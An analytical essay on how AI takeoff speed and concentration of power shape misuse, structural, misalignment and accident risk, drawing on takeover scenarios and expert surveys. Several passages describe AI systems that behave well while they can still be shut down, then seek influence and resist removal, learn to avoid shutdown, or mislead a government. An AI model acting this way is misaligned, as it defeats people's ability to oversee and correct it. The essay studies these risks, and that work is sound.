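This ranking, like the one for the fast case, is a judgement. Misuse comes first because it requires only a few people who want lasting power, and a long lead gives them the means and time to get it.

| Rank | Source | Assumption behind the rank | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse, mainly by the leader | Courts, staff and voters become dependent on the leader before they recognise the danger | Shared control of the strongest systems and effective audits for hidden loyalties would move it below structural risk |
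| 2 | Structural risk | Rival states expect permanent domination and think an attack could prevent it | Credible restraint or well-protected data centres would move it below misalignment |
| 3 | Misalignment risk | The leader uses its time to find concealed faults as well as visible ones | If fixes work only until systems become too capable, it could move to first place |
| 4 | Accident risk | The leader releases updates in stages, and essential services can run without its AI | If one supplier ran military warning systems and had no backup, it could move above misalignment |

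## How much of the difference in risk comes from speed, and how much from concentration?

Structural risk ranks first in a fast takeoff among several labs, and misuse ranks first in a slow takeoff under one leader. Those two cases differ in both speed and concentration, so comparing them can't show which variable causes the difference. We need to compare cases that differ in only one of these variables.

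Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover, by which they mean a future where AI systems make the most important decisions and pursue goals that people would reject. They classified the stories by whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved. In outer misalignment, developers train an AI towards the wrong objective, such as less reported crime instead of less crime. In inner misalignment, the AI learns some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

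| Story | Sudden jump in capability? | AI systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligent AI | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Yes | Many | Outer |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | No | One | Outer or inner |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many | Inner |
| Christiano's colluding factory and auditors | No | Many | Outer |
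| Production Web | No | Many | Outer |

Four of the seven stories combine slow progress with many AIs, and each other combination has only one. Clarke and Martin also use slightly different definitions from those above. They count AI systems, not labs, and they call a story "fast" if capability jumps suddenly, however long the takeoff lasts in calendar time.

### The two familiar combinations

In the single-AI story, which many readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a lab trains an AI in a world much like today's, perhaps to maximise production. The AI becomes superintelligent so quickly that nobody can correct it or build a rival, and it takes control. A race may have led the lab to neglect safety beforehand, but competition plays no part once the AI starts improving rapidly.

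Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow loss of control to many AIs. In part 1, companies and governments give AI systems more and more work and train them on goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime falls and recorded wealth rises, but these numbers gradually stop reflecting what people want. People lose influence without any clear turning point. In part 2, some systems learn to seek influence. They behave well while people can still shut them down. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes a few automated systems fail, the failures spread, and people can no longer remove the remaining systems.

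In Critch's Production Web scenario, AI systems each fill a market niche and link up into an economy that maximises output. Shareholders profit and resist regulation, and the machines eventually use up the water and oxygen that people need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with slow AI progress and shared power that requires no takeover or power-seeking AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and institutions that keep relying on humans lose to competitors that don't. This risk is almost entirely structural, since it could arise even if every AI did what its user asked.

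### Changing only the speed

The Flash Economy, in which many AIs share a sudden breakthrough, is close to a fast version of the Production Web and ends the same way. Clarke and Martin think the slower version gives people more opportunity to improve alignment and regulation. The Production Web therefore needs a reason why they don't. In the Flash Economy, the fatal decision is to release or share the breakthrough, after which there is little time to act, whereas in the Production Web people keep deploying dangerous systems for years while signs of danger accumulate.

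The two stories with a single winner differ in a similar way. An AI that improves almost at once starts with nearly nothing, so it has to be able to take over other people's computers, money and factories, probably by hacking and persuasion. The winner of a soft takeoff starts with a large project's resources, but has to defeat other advanced AIs as well as humans. Clarke and Martin judge that this winner needs very high ability, though not quite as high as the first AI's.

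They find that, across the seven stories, the fast ones assume more capable AI and the slow ones assume stronger competitive pressure. The pressure can come from profits, military rivalry or lobbying by those who benefit. It can also persist because the danger is unclear while incomes are rising.

The plausibility of the slow stories depends on how people would respond to repeated harm. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an unprecedented danger should produce unprecedented support for stopping it. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, because countries did not keep using them in every war where they might have helped. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers climate change as a discouraging one. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and it reached high-level politics in the late 1960s, but the problem is still growing. AI resembles climate change more closely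 if the profits come early and the harm falls mostly on outsiders. After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, leading labs paused some training for a few weeks and then resumed, which is consistent with either view.

### Changing only the number of actors

The single-AI story and Critch's Flash Economy are both fast, but they differ in how many AIs take over. In the single-AI story, the outcome depends on whether one lab's system is aligned. In the Flash Economy, many groups get the breakthrough, so an aligned system could in principle restrain the others, but none does because all the powerful systems pursue production.

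In the slow stories, if a misaligned AI is dominant, it hardly matters whether the weaker AIs are aligned. Among many AIs of similar strength, competition can push people aside even if no system wins. The process in *Gradual Disempowerment* might be slower under a single leader, but it could continue because the leader's customers would still compete.

Some dangers require several actors. In "Automated War", one of the further stories Clarke and Martin wrote by changing their assumptions, countries put their defences under AI systems that serve their own governments faithfully but misjudge one another's intentions and strength. The systems build up weapons and then fight wars they committed to in advance. This danger would not arise if one AI ran every country's defences, because it would have no opponent to misjudge.

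These comparisons change more than one factor at a time. The Flash Economy has more AIs than the single-AI story, but it also begins with a public release, which gives criminals the technology at once. Several labs could advance together while guarding their models. Some of the misuse that we might blame on having many actors therefore comes from a short diffusion lag.

The next table gives a judgement of what each change would do to each source of risk.

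| Source | Slower, with several actors | Slower, with one leader | One leader instead of several, fast takeoff | One leader instead of several, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Falls somewhat, because labs have time for repairs but still compete | Falls more, if the leader looks for concealed faults | Unclear: fewer chances of failure, but no rival AI to contain one | Unclear: less pressure to deploy faulty systems, but fewer outsiders can inspect them |
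| Misuse | Falls, because defenders face fewer new attacks at once | Unclear: courts have time to act, but the leader has time to entrench itself | Falls for outsiders and rises for the leader | Falls for outsiders and rises for the leader |
| Accidents | Falls, because testing can keep up | Falls, because the leader can release updates in stages | Fewer accidents between systems, but one fault can reach everyone | Fewer accidents between systems, but one fault can reach everyone |
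| Structural risk | Falls, because pausing costs less | May rise, because rivals can see domination coming and attack | Less racing between labs, but rival states may attack if they notice in time | Less racing between labs, but rival states have years to plan an attack |

Speed most clearly affects accidents, which are less likely in a slower takeoff whether there is one leader or several. Concentration mainly determines who can misuse AI. At either speed, it reduces the danger from criminals and increases the danger from the leader.

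The effect of speed on structural risk depends on how concentrated power is. Slower progress lowers the risk among equal labs but may raise it when one state dominates, so an estimate based only on equal labs would be wrong for a world with one leader.

### Time helps those who can afford to use it

The risk of misalignment depends on speed and concentration together. Suppose a takeoff lasts either one year or ten, and that a lab nearly level with its rivals spends 5 percent of its effort on safety because it fears falling behind, while a lab with a secure lead spends 50 percent. Multiplying the length of the takeoff in months by the share spent on safety gives the amount of safety work, measured in months of the whole lab's effort.

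| | Secure leader, 50 percent on safety | Lab near parity, 5 percent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| One-year takeoff | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Ten-year takeoff | 60 months | 6 months |

Slowing the takeoff adds 54 months of safety work if the lab has a secure lead, but only 5.4 months if it doesn't. So we can't divide the benefit into one part due to speed and another due to concentration. The table also assumes that the leader wants safety. If the leader also spent only 5 percent on safety, its lead would add no safety work.

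*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem. In its main scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of losing control of AI. The 75 percent figure is the group's opinion, not a measurement. Gan asks whether a lab can keep the monthly risk below about 1 percent without slowing down so much that a rival overtakes it.

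By the end of the takeoff, the lab has to make its models about 57 times safer than they would otherwise be. This takes at least 17.2 months, even with all its computing power devoted to safety. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader can take up to 30 months. If the rival were level with it, the leader would have only 18 months, too few to do this safety work and also develop its models on schedule.

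Gan assumes that each extra unit of safety effort brings less benefit than the one before, so a lab that spent 5 percent would do better than the simple multiplication above implies. Gan also models the rival as a fixed time limit. A real rival that learned the leader had paused might slow down too, or it might speed up.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

Most writers who compare the two speeds prefer a slow takeoff, but some of their reasons depend on concentration. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give three:

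- Safety researchers would have time to study the kind of AI that actually emerged, which could make their work several times more valuable.
- Concern would spread through society, producing perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.
- Developers would probably license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up, so the world would be more likely to stay multipolar.

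The third reason doesn't apply to a slow takeoff under one leader. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure that a multipolar world is better overall, but they think it would preserve more of the existing balance of power and depend less on any single AI. The other two reasons are also weaker under one leader, because outsiders who are eager to help may be unable to study the most advanced systems.

They also recommend that researchers prepare mainly for a fast takeoff, even though a slow one is preferable. If progress is slow, many other people will eventually work on safety. If it is fast, work done beforehand will make up a much larger share of all safety work.

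Altman has argued that the safest path is for human-level AI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument without fully endorsing it. The argument is that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to dangers they can see. Waiting could also make the takeoff faster by creating a compute overhang, a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use. For example, a ban on large training runs might leave many idle chips available when it ended.

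This argument depends on there being a few companies near the frontier, rather than one leader or hundreds of competitors. The reasoning is that coordination is easier while the leading labs are few, Western and mostly aware of the risks. The leading labs still partly fit that description, but Chinese labs are only months behind the American leaders. A long slowdown in the United States could therefore let them catch up, ending the conditions that were supposed to make the slowdown possible.

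One reader objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader imagined two worlds. In one, takeoff is fast, alignment is hard, and faster work by companies reduces humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs matter, alignment is easier, and faster work raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, faster work raises the average chance of survival from 3 to 25 percent. Nearly all of that gain depends on the guess of 50 percent, so the example gives little reason to believe the argument.

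*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also favours slow takeoff, with more reservations. It treats a fast takeoff as a gamble on one team, and says a slow one would probably involve more projects, any of which could go wrong. This comparison changes both speed and concentration. A fast takeoff among several labs would be a gamble on every team at once.

Small steps can also add up to a large danger. If a slow takeoff had 50 steps, each with an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 40 percent. Engineers can learn from each step, but people may also grow less careful each time nothing goes wrong. Even visible failures may not make later steps safer. In "Compounding Disasters", another of Clarke and Martin's invented stories, an AI adviser misleads a government, autonomous weapons attack cities, and each disaster leaves society less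 able to deal with the next.

### What researchers expected

Expert opinion can't yet separate the two variables either. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, questioned 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. Clarke and Martin report these average shares:

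| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| Single superintelligent AI | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% |
| War and misuse together | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. They also differ slightly from the published summary, which gives an average of at least 15 percent each for war and misuse.

Respondents disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The respondents had all chosen to work on these risks, and they answered before ChatGPT was released and before most of the evidence now available.

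The two Christiano scenarios together received about twice the share of the single-AI story, but this may not mean that researchers feared slow, shared takeoffs more than fast ones with a single winner. The single-AI option combined speed and concentration by describing one system that "quickly" became capable of world domination. A respondent might have rejected it because a quick takeoff seemed unlikely or because a single winner did. No option clearly described either a fast takeoff among several labs or a slow one under one leader, so people who expected those might have chosen "other".

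A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers more kinds of harm but still doesn't separate the effects of speed and concentration. Its 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent, followed by centralisation of power, at 23.5 percent. The question did not cover how fast AI would advance or how many actors would lead. A survey that separated the two would have to ask the same people how likely each of the four combinations of speed and concentration is, and how dangerous it would be if it happened.

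### Objections to a two-by-two table

Speed and concentration are matters of degree, and some of the most detailed forecasts fall between the categories. Gan's scenario has an 18-month takeoff, which is between fast and slow as defined here. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubled twelve times during those 18 months, the leading country would be between 6 and 40 times as capable as its rival. The rival might be able to resist at the lower figure but perhaps not at the higher one, so even a good estimate of the margin could leave the outcome uncertain.

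Some writers also still use "slow" to mean "smooth." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a slow takeoff as continuous, observable progress that may still be superexponential, and reserves "fast" for sudden gains that outpace what outsiders can observe. By that definition, a nine-month takeoff could be slow if people could see each step. Visibility matters because a rival state must see progress to respond to it, but calendar time matters too, because a court needs months or years to act however clearly it can see what is happening.

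Both variables can change during a takeoff. Labs may be close together for years and then move far apart when growth accelerates, and a theft or a merger could change the number of leading actors in a day. A takeoff might therefore start in one cell of the table and end in another, and a safeguard designed for the first cell, such as an agreement among equals, could fail when people most needed it.

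Speed and concentration also affect each other, which limits how much a government can learn from the controlled comparisons. Holding the number of actors fixed isolates the effect of slower progress. But a real policy that slowed the leader would also give its rivals time to catch up, so it would change both speed and concentration. Suppose a three-month pause lowers the risk of misalignment but turns a secure lead into a close race. The pause could then increase the total risk, even though slower progress would have reduced it if the lead had stayed the same.

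The most serious objection is that the difficulty of alignment may matter more than speed or concentration. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists this first among possible disagreements. If ordinary methods work well, most labs could build aligned AI even in a hurry, and if no available method works, extra time may only delay the failure. In Gan's scenario, if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the lab would need at least 34 months, so even a one-year lead would not give it enough time.

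But easy alignment would reduce only one of the four sources of risk, so the table would still be relevant. An AI that reliably follows its owner's orders is also a better tool for seizing power. If labs learned to build such systems, concentration would matter more than it does now, because how the leading AI was used would depend on the intentions of whoever controlled it.
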